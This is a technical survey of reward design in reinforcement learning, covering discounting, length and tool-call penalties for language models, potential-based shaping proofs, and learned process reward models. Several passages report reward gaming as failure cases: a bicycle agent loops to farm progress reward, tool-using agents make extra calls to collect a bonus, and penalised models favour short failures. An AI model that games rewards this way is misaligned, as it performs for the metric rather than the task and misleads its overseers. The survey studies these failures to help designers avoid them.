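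How close γ has to be to 1 depends on the task. Suppose one method always succeeds in 400 steps, and another succeeds 60% of the time in 300 steps and otherwise earns nothing. The extra 100 steps multiply the reliable method's reward by γ¹⁰⁰, which is 0.905 at γ = 0.999 but only 0.366 at γ = 0.99. The unreliable method has the higher expected return whenever this factor is below 0.6, which happens for any γ below about 0.995.

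On very long tasks, discounting also gives an agent almost no incentive to finish sooner. With γ = 0.99, arriving at step 10 instead of step 20 raises the return by 0.087. Arriving at step 1,000 instead of step 1,010 raises it by about 0.000004, which would be too small to detect in any learned value estimate. With a time penalty of 0.001 per step, arriving 10 steps earlier saves 0.01 in both cases. At 50 steps a second, γ = 0.99 reduces a reward to a tenth of its value in 4.6 seconds, while the espresso task allows 200 seconds.

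Knox recommends leaving tasks with a definite end undiscounted and using the reward to specify how quickly the agent should finish. The learning algorithm may still use a discount to keep training stable, but the designer should judge the result by the undiscounted return. For a task of thousands of steps, a time penalty combined with a large enough penalty for failure is easier to reason about than a discount factor of 0.9999.

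### How a constant changes exploration

A fixed per-step reward or penalty can change what an agent learns even when it does not change the best policy. Value-based methods compare value estimates, which usually start near 0.

In the same ten-cell corridor, an agent uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 1 and always picks the action with the highest estimate. If each step gives a reward of −0.1, the first move right from cell 1 lowers that action's estimate to −0.1. The agent hasn't tried moving left, so that estimate is still 0 and it goes left on its next visit to cell 1. Actions it has tried have lower estimates than untried ones, so it keeps trying new actions and moves through the corridor. If each step instead gives a reward of 0.1 and the agent happens to go left first, it hits the wall and the estimate for left rises to 0.1. The estimate for right is still 0, so the agent keeps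 going left and never leaves cell 1, while the estimate for left rises towards 10.

*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to neural networks. It shows that adding b to every reward has the same effect as starting all the estimates b/(1−γ) lower. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 is like starting them 10 higher. A negative shift therefore makes the agent optimistic about untried actions, and a positive shift makes it pessimistic. The equivalence is exact only if episodes never end, because otherwise the total that b adds depends on T.

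In their experiments, subtracting 0.5 from each reward helped a deep Q-network on MountainCar, where a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, and on four grid mazes. Part of the gain may come from the direct incentive to finish, because a step cost also makes reaching the exit more valuable relative to staying in the maze. A curiosity bonus, which rewards visits to unfamiliar states to encourage exploration, made the same network perform worse. The bonus starts out positive almost everywhere, so it acts like a positive shift. Subtracting a constant to keep the bonus negative solved the problem.

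Pessimism is useful when the agent learns only from recorded data and can't test its estimates by acting. In that setting, a positive shift improved two standard algorithms and a negative shift made them worse. Sun and colleagues have no theory for choosing the size of the shift.

In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) studied tasks that never end, where adding the same constant to every reward can't change the ranking of policies. They added constants from −8 to 8 to the rewards in a queue-management problem, and Q-learning progressed at very different speeds depending on the constant. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward removed this variation. At a discount factor of γ = 0.999, it also reduced typical learned values from 1,434 to 0.51, so the network could represent the differences between actions instead of a large shared offset.

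The same correction can ruin a task that ends. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid where the agent receives a reward of −1 on every step until it reaches the goal. The average reward is −1, so subtracting it turns every reward into 0 and makes all policies equally good. A designer who relies on a time penalty should therefore check that the training software doesn't subtract the mean reward.

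### Charging language models for length

Extra steps take a language model more computing time, so developers often add a penalty per token, turn or tool call. Under GRPO without discounting, a penalty on every token is equivalent to a single penalty at the end for the total number of tokens.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tests the simplest version on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of 0.005 for every token. After 50 training steps, the average answer on the GSM8K school mathematics benchmark had shrunk from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average total reward still rose from 0.147 to 0.209, because shorter answers reduced the average penalty by 0.245, while lower accuracy reduced the average reward for correct answers by only 0.183.

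If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token carries a penalty of 0.005, a 78-token attempt is worth making only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 39 percentage points. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, the model before training answered 15.3% of problems correctly, using 97.3 tokens on average, for an average reward of −0.33. Stopping almost immediately would have scored about 0.

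A length penalty can reduce accuracy in larger models too. *Length Value Model* (2026) reports that a version of Qwen3-30B trained with one scored almost nine points lower on the AIME 2025 competition problems. Ayoub and colleagues got better results with a discount. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, so every wrong answer scored 0 at any length.

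| Method | Model and test | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge of 0.005 per token (*Selective Latent Thinking*) | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 78 → 29 | 53.9% → 35.6% |
| Length penalty (*Length Value Model*) | Qwen3-30B, AIME 2025 | 6,595 → 5,599 | 60.0% → 51.3% |
| Discount (Ayoub and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 218 → 170 | 91.1% → 91.1% |
| Discount (Ayoub and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 491 → 385 | 64.8% → 64.6% |
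| Discount (Ayoub and colleagues) | Phi-4, Olympiad problems | 1,060 → 708 | 36.9% → 35.7% |

The rows don't allow a fair comparison of penalties and discounts, because the first two compare a model before and after training with the penalty, while the other three compare two trained models, one with the discount and one without. Ayoub and colleagues also chose the γ that gave the shortest answers without reducing training accuracy, and where necessary gave the discounted models more attempts so that they trained on as many tokens as the undiscounted ones. Nobody seems to have tuned the 0.005 penalty as carefully. The results show that a model can use a fifth to a third fewer tokens with little or no loss of accuracy, if the penalty or discount is mild enough.

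Applying the discount only to the reasoning helped. When it covered the complete response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 point, because the model sometimes dropped required formatting tags or zeros from long numbers. Limiting how much the model could change between updates also helped, since a strong incentive for brevity can make the model stop early and lose the ability to reason.

GRPO can magnify a small length penalty because it usually divides each attempt's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose the penalty varies by about 0.01 between attempts. If half of the attempts are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and the penalty contributes about 0.02 to the advantages. If all the attempts are correct, or all are wrong, only length separates their scores, and the penalty's contribution grows fiftyfold to about 1. On a problem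 the model can't yet solve, the update then favours the shortest failure. *The Overthinker's DIET* (2025) derives this distortion and normalises the outcome and the penalty separately before combining them. This makes the penalty's weight predictable, but the update still favours the shortest failure unless the penalty applies only to correct answers.

A uniform penalty also applies equally to necessary and redundant steps. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), penalising every reasoning step equally severely reduced accuracy on AIME problems, which need long solutions. A penalty on total length shortened answers by more than 56% on average but lowered the score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 3.9 points. A selective penalty on steps reduced the average length from 4,676 to 3,486 tokens with no loss of accuracy.

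### Charging for turns and tool calls

For an agent that uses tools, the right number of steps is harder to guess, because too few can be as harmful as too many. *SearchArt* (2026), from a team at Huawei Cloud, trains a web-search agent that tended to repeat unproductive searches until it had no room left to answer. Its reward includes a term based on the share of the maximum number of turns that the agent uses. The term rises from −1 for almost no turns to 1, stays at 1 over a middle range, then falls back to −1 at the limit. An extra turn therefore raises the reward early on, leaves it unchanged in the middle range, and lowers it after that.

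The turn term doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so if its weight is too large, a wrong answer can earn more than a correct one. If a correct answer earns 1 and the turn term has weight λ, a wrong answer of ideal length earns λ and a correct one of the worst length earns 1 − λ. Leaving aside a separate reward for correct formatting, λ must be below 0.5 for correct answers always to earn more than wrong ones. SearchArt's benchmark scores also reflect new training tasks and fine-tuning, so they don't isolate the effect of this term.

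Other developers set the reference from the agent's own attempts. A method called OTC uses the fewest tool calls in any correct attempt in a group. *CARE-PO* (2026) points out that this reference drifts as the policy changes. One lucky guess without any calls can set it to zero, and every attempt that used calls to check an answer then looks wasteful. *CARE-PO* also cites evidence that an efficiency reward can make all the scores in a group equal, which leaves GRPO with no learning signal.

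*AdaTIR* (2026) reports that OTC lost 14.2% in accuracy, while its own penalty, which accounts for problem difficulty, cut tool calls by 44.4% and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 6.6 points over the baseline. The comparison with OTC is loose because OTC's agent could make up to three calls per problem and AdaTIR's only one.

*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty on tool calls early in training can teach a model to avoid tools before it has learned when they help. A designer can introduce the penalty later, or restrict it to calls that are clearly bad. *ToolSciVer* (2026) uses graded penalties for malformed calls, failed executions and repeated errors, and training ran more smoothly than with a coarser penalty for the same faults.

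Rewarding tool calls can make an agent use tools more without making it much more accurate. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) studied agents that can use tools to inspect an image while answering questions about it. With ordinary training, tool use fell almost to zero while accuracy improved. A bonus for using tools kept the agents calling them, but accuracy on a test of spatial reasoning rose only modestly, to 59.9%. The agents had learned to collect the bonus, and most of the extra calls contributed little to the answers.

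## Rewarding progress without changing the best policy

A designer can reward only the steps that bring the agent closer to its goal, instead of giving a fixed amount per step. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) recounts that an apparently reasonable reward for progress led the agent to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. The agent earned reward on the part of each loop that headed towards the goal, and there was no penalty for the part that led away.

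The same failure can occur in the ten-cell corridor. Suppose each move to the right earns 0.1, each move to the left earns 0, and reaching the goal still earns 1. With γ = 0.99, walking directly to the goal gives a return of 1.79. An agent that shuttles between cells 1 and 2 forever never reaches the goal, but it earns 0.1 on every second move, for a return of 5.03.

A penalty of 0.1 for each move to the left nearly fixes this. But the penalty comes one step after the reward, so discounting reduces it to 0.099, and the first round trip still gains 0.1 − 0.099 = 0.001. The reward has to account for the discount to remove this gain completely.

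### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that works. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this shaping reward to each move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential can be any function of the state, such as the distance covered or the number of sub-goals completed. The best policy stays the same whichever function the designer chooses, provided the potential is zero wherever an episode ends.

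To prove this, add up the discounted shaping rewards along an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to Φ(s₂) and every later potential except the last. After N steps, the sum is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode ends in a state with zero potential, the first term is zero. If the episode never ends, the term shrinks to zero as N grows, as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't affect that, because s₀ is where it started. Every policy's return from s₀ changes by this same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Advantages don't change either, because Q(s, a) and V(s) both fall by Φ(s).

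In the corridor, suppose the potential is 0 in cell 1, rises by 0.1 per cell to 0.8 in cell 9, and is 0 at the goal. Moving from cell 1 to cell 2 then earns 0.099, and moving back loses 0.1, which discounting reduces to 0.099, so the round trip earns nothing. An agent that walks straight to the goal gains a little on each of its first eight moves. It loses 0.8 on the ninth, so its total reward on that move, including the reward for reaching the goal, is only 0.2. Its return is still 0.923, as it was without shaping.

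### What "necessary" means here

Ng and colleagues also proved that a shaping reward must have this form to guarantee, without assumptions about the task, that the best policy stays the same. A shaping reward without this form may make a worse policy look best in some task, though not necessarily in the task at hand.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.001 each time it bumps into the wall to the left of cell 1. No potential function produces this reward, but it doesn't change the best policy in a ten-cell corridor, because bumping into the wall forever returns 0.1 and walking to the goal returns 0.923. In a corridor of 1,000 cells, walking to the goal returns only about 0.00004, so the best policy is to keep bumping into the wall.

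A designer who knows how a task works can therefore safely change its rewards in more ways than the theorem suggests. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, distinguish the changes that are safe in every task from the larger set that is safe in a particular task. For example, if an action has several random outcomes with known probabilities, the designer can move reward from one outcome to another as long as the average stays the same. The potential-based form is most useful when nobody knows the task well enough to check that average.

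### Endings and time limits

The proof requires the potential to be zero at the end of the episode, which a designer can easily overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for the first exit and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the agent prefers the exit with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

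Setting the potential of both exits to 0 restores the original choice between 0 and 100. Dropping the shaping reward on the last move is not enough, because the states just before the exits can also have unequal potentials. Designers are especially likely to leave an exit with a nonzero potential when they base potentials on distance. A pit beside the goal then has almost the same potential as the goal, so an agent that falls in keeps nearly all its credit for progress unless the designer sets the pit's potential to 0.

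Grześ's rule also covers episodes that stop because time runs out. Suppose the corridor has a limit of 200 moves, γ is 1, and the potential rises by 0.2 per cell, reaching 1.6 in cell 9. An agent that steps back and forth until time runs out, ending in cell 9, keeps 1.6, while one that enters the goal keeps only the reward of 1. If the potential is set to 0 at the time limit, the last move cancels the shaping reward collected so far, so the agent that loiters ends with a total of 0.

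If the time limit is only a training convenience and the algorithm bootstraps from the last state, as Pardo and colleagues recommend, that state should keep its ordinary potential. The algorithm adds its estimate of the state's shaped value, which is already lower by Φ(s_N), so the estimate cancels the shaping credit for reaching that state. Setting the potential to zero as well would remove the credit twice.

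### Why standing still can earn a reward

The theorem fixes the discounted total of the shaping rewards from a given starting point, though the rewards on individual steps can differ. Suppose the potential is minus the number of moves left to the goal, and the agent can also stand still. Five moves from the goal, the potential is −5, so standing still earns −5γ + 5, or 0.05 at γ = 0.99. Standing there forever earns a discounted total of 5. An agent that walks directly to the goal earns between 1.00 and 1.04 on each of its five moves, which also gives a discounted total of 5. The shaping rewards therefore favour neither behaviour, but only the agent that walks to the goal also gets the reward for reaching it.

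On a long task, these rewards can make it hard to tell steps toward the goal from steps away from it. The table shows the shaping rewards in a corridor of 1,000 cells at γ = 0.99.

| Potential and position | One cell forward | Standing still | One cell back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the distance left, 900 cells from the goal | 9.99 | 9.00 | 8.01 |
| Distance covered, 500 cells from the start | −4.01 | −5.00 | −5.99 |

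Moving forward always earns the most, but with the first potential a retreat also earns a large positive reward, and with the second even progress earns a negative one. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, derive when the shaping reward has the wrong sign. With a positive potential, an improvement earns a negative reward if it is smaller than Φ(s) × (1−γ)/γ. With a negative potential, a retreat earns a positive reward if it is smaller than |Φ(s)| × (1−γ)/γ. For steps of one cell at γ = 0.99, the sign is wrong once the potential's size exceeds 99, close to the rough horizon of 100 steps.

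Müller and Kudenko's remedy is a potential that grows exponentially, so that each step forward multiplies it by more than 1/γ. On very long tasks, the potential has to grow enormously. Over 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99, the last potential has to be about 23,000 times the first. In their experiments, the potential grew by a factor of 32 from the lowest state to the highest, which at γ = 0.99 is enough for about 345 equal steps.

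### The same thing as a better first guess

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that potential-based shaping amounts to choosing an agent's initial value estimates. The paper compares two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards and starts with all its estimates at 0. The other receives no shaping rewards and starts with its estimate for every action in state s at the potential, Φ(s). If both agents have the same experiences, they make the same changes to their estimates throughout training.

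The reason is visible in the Q-learning update. With shaping, the correction is proportional to

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Grouping each potential with the estimate for the same state turns this into the ordinary correction for an agent whose estimates are all higher by Φ. The two agents' estimates therefore always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect any rule that chooses actions by comparing their estimates.

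Shaping is a hint about which states are valuable, and experience gradually overrides the hint if it is wrong. If an agent keeps its value estimates in a table, the designer can set the starting values directly. A neural network has no such table, which is one reason to use a shaping reward instead.

The equivalence also suggests a harmless version of the time penalty. Suppose the potential is 0 in states that end the episode and 10 in all others. At γ = 0.99, the agent receives −0.1 on each ordinary step and −10 on the step that ends the episode. The discounted total is −10 however long the episode lasts, so falling into a pit no longer reduces the penalty. The penalty doesn't make a quick finish more valuable, but it encourages the agent to try new actions, as Sun and colleagues' negative shift does. Müller and Kudenko point out that the earlier method lacks this adjustment at the end of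 the episode.

### Why harmless shaping can be useless

A shaping reward that preserves the best policy doesn't necessarily help the agent find it sooner. In *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) showed that using each state's optimal value as its potential gives the best actions an average shaped reward of zero and all others a negative one. Müller and Kudenko tested Q-learning with this potential on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned quickly when its value estimates started at 0, but had not learned the task after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

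As with a fixed reward per step, the starting value matters because the agent compares actions it has tried with ones it hasn't. If all estimates start at Q₀, an action's estimate goes up after the first try only if the shaped reward is greater than (1−γ)Q₀. With Q₀ = 1, even the best actions fall short of this threshold, while with Q₀ = −1, some bad actions exceed it.

Making the potential larger doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the potential in the corridor again rises by 0.2 per cell, and estimates start at 0. The total reward for the last move is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the agent's estimate for the correct move falls the first time it reaches the goal. For a task with one reward at the goal and a fixed reward everywhere else, Müller and Kudenko show that the potential's range has to stay within the difference between those two rewards, which is 1 here.

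They instead shift the potential by a constant in every state except those that end the episode. This adds the same amount, b, to the reward for every step that doesn't end the episode. If r is the task's usual reward per step and Q₀ is the starting value of the agent's estimates, choosing b = (1−γ)Q₀ − r makes the first updates depend only on the potential. On another grid task, they combined three starting values with different shifts, using a potential that was a perfect guide to the goal. When only reaching the goal gave a reward, agents found the best policy within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched the starting value.

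The shift has a drawback when the episode ends. If each step gives a reward of −1, γ is 0.95 and estimates start at 0, the matching shift cancels the step penalty but adds 20 to the reward for ending the episode. In Müller and Kudenko's grid, the agent also received this 20 when an episode ran out of time. In some runs the agent learned very quickly, while in others it kept returning to the state where an earlier episode had timed out.

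With neural networks, the exact shift was less important, though its sign still mattered. On Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of −1 and the potential was the car's speed, the agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and did best with 1. On Cart Pole, where the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it keeps a pole balanced, any positive shift ruined performance.

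Correct potential-based shaping may have no effect on language models trained with GRPO. With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, shaping changes the total reward of every attempt in a group by the same −Φ(s₀), which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average. Shaping can help only if the algorithm assigns different credit to different steps.

### Advice about actions

Sometimes a designer knows which action is good but has no score for the state. The potential can depend on the action too, but then the cancellation leaves −Φ(s, a) instead of −Φ(s). Because this term differs between actions, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to its estimate of each action's value before choosing. Without this correction, it can settle on a worse policy.

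Behboudian and colleagues found this error in dynamic potential-based advice, a published method that learns a potential from arbitrary advice while the agent trains. The agent has to add back the current potential, but the method's inventors had relied on the initial one and argued that no correction was necessary if it started at zero. On a two-by-two grid with advice that led away from the goal, the corrected method learned the best policy, while the original never did, even with extra exploration.

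The correction also removed the benefit of good advice, and the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. In this method, positive advice makes the learned potential increasingly negative. Adding back the latest potential therefore takes away more than the earlier shaping rewards gave, which discourages the recommended action.

Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the reward. The agent learns one set of values from the task and another from the advice, and uses a weighted sum of the two to choose actions. The weight on the advice starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0, after which the agent uses only the values learned from the task. Good advice sped up learning on a 20-by-20 grid and on Cart Pole, and bad advice on the two-by-two grid did no lasting harm. However, they chose the rate of decline to suit the advice.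 On the small grid, they phased out bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50, but a designer usually won't know in advance whether the advice is good.

PIES did less well on a much harder task. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, where agents usually need a curiosity bonus. PIES did well at first, but its score fell as the bonus faded and never recovered. It finished below an agent that kept the bonus, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

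Another method that leaves the best policy unchanged gives the agent bonuses throughout the episode and subtracts them all on the last step. For the discounted total to cancel, a bonus of 1 on the first step requires a deduction of 1/γᴺ⁻¹ on step N. At γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, that is about 23,000. In Forbes and colleagues' tests, agents trained this way never scored a point. Subtracting each bonus one step after it is given avoids such large deductions, but agents trained that way still did significantly worse than those given the plain bonus.

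Forbes and colleagues' own method allows the total bonus to depend on the agent's actions. It uses separate value estimates for the game's rewards and the bonus. If an action is worse than average by the game's rewards alone, the method lowers its bonus just enough to keep it worse than average overall. If an action is at least average, the method raises its bonus where necessary to keep it at least average overall. A version that gradually phased in these corrections beat the plain bonus (p = 0.038, with 20 runs each). The proof that the best policy stays the same requires accurate value estimates, which are hard to get early in training, when the agent has seen few rewards.

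### Potentials that change during training

A potential can also change as the agent learns, for instance when a vision-language model that scores progress from images receives further training. Behboudian and colleagues explain that the terms still cancel if the rewards for entering and leaving a state both use the potential that state had when the agent arrived.

This is harder to arrange in an algorithm that reuses stored experience. Suppose the agent recorded one action in a state when its potential was 0.2, and another action in the same state when its potential was 0.5. The shaping reward for the second action has 0.3 more subtracted from it, so that action looks worse for a reason unrelated to the task. Recalculating the shaping rewards from the current potential removes the mismatch between records, but the value estimates still reflect the old potential and need time to adjust.

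Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares 12 families of methods whose rewards change during training. The established guarantees cover fixed potentials. Bahrpeyma examines the further conditions required for these guarantees to hold when a system uses stored experience, learned critics or rescaled rewards. Researchers do not yet know how quickly a potential can change without destabilising the agent.

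### Paying for the change or the level

In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) used rewards for changes in progress to train language-model agents to answer questions about a series of images. Once an image leaves view, the agent can use what it saw only if it has written a note. A program divides each task into sub-goals, some of which depend on others, and checks which the agent has completed with valid evidence. The potential is essentially the share of sub-goals completed, with partial credit for retrieving the right notes. After each action, the agent receives the change in this potential, minus a penalty for any error.

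This reward uses the potential-based form but does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The potential keeps its value at the end of the episode, and there is no separate reward for the outcome. Apart from error penalties, an agent that completes seven of eight equal sub-goals therefore receives 0.875 in total. If the final potential were zero, every attempt would earn the same total for progress, and the agent could not learn from it. The safeguard is instead that only a fully completed task earns full credit.

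Chen and colleagues compared this reward with one equal to the current level of progress, given after every action. They trained the same 3B model with each reward, using the same training budget and update rule, and tested the resulting models on 500 tasks. Strict success requires a correct answer and valid evidence for every sub-goal.

| Reward for progress | Strict success, 500 tasks | Strict success, 200 fresh tasks | Average share of sub-goals completed, 500 tasks |
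|---|---|---|---|
| Change in progress | 25.8% | 15.5% | 51.8% |
| Level of progress | 22.6% | 12.0% | 49.4% |
| None, error penalties only | 23.8% | 12.5% | 54.1% |

Rewarding the change in progress rather than its level raised strict success by 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 5.6). Chen and colleagues attribute this to the level reward counting the same achievement repeatedly. In a 16-step episode with eight equal sub-goals, completing one at step 3 adds 1/8 to the level reward at each of steps 3 to 16, or 1.75 in total, while the change reward gives 1/8 once.

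The update rule makes this worse because it bases each action's weight on its immediate reward and gives a positive weight to any action with a positive reward. After the first completed sub-goal, the level reward is positive even for a useless action, so training can reinforce that action. The change reward for the same action is 0, so the action doesn't contribute to the update.

This comparison gives weaker evidence that rewarding progress helps at all. The agent trained with the change reward succeeded on only 10 more of the 500 tasks (2 percentage points) than the agent trained without a progress reward, and Chen and colleagues give no confidence interval for that difference. But the agent without a progress reward completed a larger share of the sub-goals on average.

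A separate test on a 7B model gave a larger difference. Replacing a reward for the final answer with the progress reward, while still applying the update to individual actions, raised strict success from 53.5% to 60.0% on 200 tasks. However, strict success depends on the evidence as well as the answer, and only the progress reward gave credit for evidence.

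## Training a model to score each step

*ViStep-RL* could reward progress because a program could check each sub-goal. Nobody knows how to write such a program for a line of mathematical argument, or for a camera image of a half-open drawer. In these cases, designers can train a second model to score each step and use its scores as rewards. When the steps come from a language model, researchers call the second model a process reward model.

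### Marks from people and from sampled continuations

The most direct way to train a scorer is to have people mark individual steps as right or wrong. The standard example, described in Chen and colleagues' survey of long-horizon agents, is PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human labels that OpenAI researchers collected for steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems. A scorer trained on these labels did significantly better than one trained only on whether the final answers were right. Chen and colleagues also note that no agent project could afford that much labelling for every new task.

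If a program can check the final answer, it can also label each step. It cuts the solution off after that step, has a language model finish it several times, and counts how many attempts reach the correct answer. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes the usual estimate, the probability of eventually reaching the correct answer from that point. Suppose 3 of 8 continuations succeed before a step and 6 of 8 succeed after it. The estimated chance of success rises from 0.375 to 0.75, so the step's reward is the difference, 0.375.

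Eight continuations give only a rough estimate. If a step had no effect and every continuation had an even chance of success, the number of successes would still rise by three or more about one time in ten. Using 128 continuations would cut the typical error to a quarter, but even 8 per step means 160 extra completions for a 20-step solution. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that a real robot can't use this method because nobody can put it back into the same intermediate state many times.

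Some projects use a coarser label. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, counted a step as correct if any of 8 continuations succeeded. Under this rule, the states before and after the step in the example get the same label, so the labels don't show the improvement. A state with only a 10% chance of success per continuation is labelled correct 57% of the time.

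### Correct steps and useful steps

A step can be correct without making success more likely. For example, copying out the numbers in a question hardly changes the chance of solving the problem, but a scorer trained on correctness should give it a high score. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) argued that a step's reward should be the change it makes in the chance of success. This change is the step's advantage under the policy that writes the rest of the solution.

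A reward for progress is the change in a potential, here the agent's chance of success, over one step. Because that chance ends at 1 or 0, an agent that starts at 0.375 receives a total of 0.625 if it succeeds and −0.375 if it fails, however many steps it takes. Rewards for correctness can keep accumulating, since with scores of 0.9 per step, every extra step adds 0.9 to the total.

Setlur and colleagues call the policy that writes the continuations the "prover" and recommend using a different policy from the one being trained. The policy-gradient update already estimates the agent's own advantages, and these are all close to zero if the agent fails from nearly every state. A prover that succeeds from nearly every state has the same problem, because it can recover from any bad step. A useful prover can be weaker than the agent, as long as its results distinguish good steps from bad ones and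 its behaviour isn't too different from the agent's.

Setlur and colleagues trained scorers to predict this kind of progress and compared them with scorers trained on final answers. Searching for solutions with the progress scorers was more than 8% more accurate and 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient than with the final-answer scorers. In reinforcement learning, they report a sixfold gain in sample efficiency, which they call one of the first results of its kind. Some later methods, including the one in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), estimate progress from the trained policy itself, without a separate scorer.

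### Learning step scores from whole episodes

A scorer can also learn from comparisons between complete episodes, with no labels on steps and no extra continuations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called OPRL. After each batch of episodes, a test of the outcome sorts them into better and worse. The scorer is a second language model, and training raises the probability it gives to the better episodes, relative to the agent's current policy, and lowers it for the worse ones. An action a then earns

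r = β × log(π_scorer(a) / π_agent(a))

with β = 0.05. If the scorer gives an action a probability of 0.6 and the agent's policy gives it 0.3, the action earns about 0.035. OPRL standardises these step rewards across a group of attempts and adds them to the usual advantage from the outcome. The scorer and the agent train in alternation, so the scorer keeps up as the agent's behaviour changes.

Liu and colleagues tested OPRL with 7B models on WebShop, where an agent must find and buy an item that fits a request, and on VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which some mistakes can't be undone. The table gives average success rates over three runs, with standard deviations.

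| Training | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 14.1% |
| Outcome reward only (RLOO) | 77.4 ± 1.1% | 86.3 ± 0.6% |
| GiGPO, which compares actions taken in identical states | 84.1 ± 3.9% | 85.9 ± 2.6% |
| OPRL | 86.5 ± 2.8% | 91.7 ± 1.2% |

OPRL clearly outperformed training on the outcome reward alone, but its lead over GiGPO on WebShop was smaller than the variation between runs. In single-run tests on WebShop, the full method reached 89.1%. Adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before computing advantages gave 81.3%, and scoring each token instead of each turn gave 82.0%.

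Comparisons between episodes also work when no program can check the result. In SOTOPIA, a role-playing environment, GPT-4o judges how well each character achieves its goals on a scale from 0 to 10. Liu and colleagues report gains of up to 14% and 48% on the hard scenarios, but the scores rose by 0.14 points (from 7.92 to 8.06) and 0.48 points (from 6.68 to 7.16), or about 2% and 7%.

The OPRL paper also proves that a perfectly trained scorer's step rewards add up to the episode's underlying quality plus a constant, and concludes that the best policy stays the same. But the proof is about the sum of the step rewards, and OPRL's update credits each action only with its own step reward, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

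### Learning progress from the order of video frames

A recording of a successful attempt contains a rough measure of progress, because later frames are usually closer to the goal. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, train a vision model on pairs of frames from such videos. For frames u and v of a video with T frames, the model learns to predict

d = (v − u) / (T − 1)

For a 101-frame video, the model is trained to predict 0.25 for frames 20 and 45, and −0.25 for the same frames in reverse order. Training favours pairs of frames that are close together because the reward depends on small changes. The trained model then compares the camera images from before and after each of the agent's actions, and its prediction becomes the reward for that action. The agent also gets a larger reward for success.

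The videos don't record the motor commands, so the agent has to find its own actions that produce a similar sequence of images.

The main experiment used ten simulated tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, in which a robot arm opens doors, presses buttons or puts a ball in a basket. Each task had 100 videos from a scripted expert. The agents trained for 200,000 steps, with eight runs per method. The comparison included three other methods that learn to estimate progress from video, three methods that reward similarity to the expert's videos, direct copying with access to the expert's actions, and Meta-World's hand-written reward.

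TimeRewarder had the highest success rate and learned fastest on nine of the ten tasks, and it succeeded almost every time on nine. It also beat the hand-written reward on nine, which Liu, Wen and colleagues attribute to that reward giving little guidance before the arm touches the object.

Without training on reversed pairs, success fell sharply on the basketball task and on one where the arm pushes a kettle with a stick, because the model scored failed grasps as partial progress. On three tasks, combining 20 videos of people doing the same thing with a single simulated video worked much better than using either source alone.

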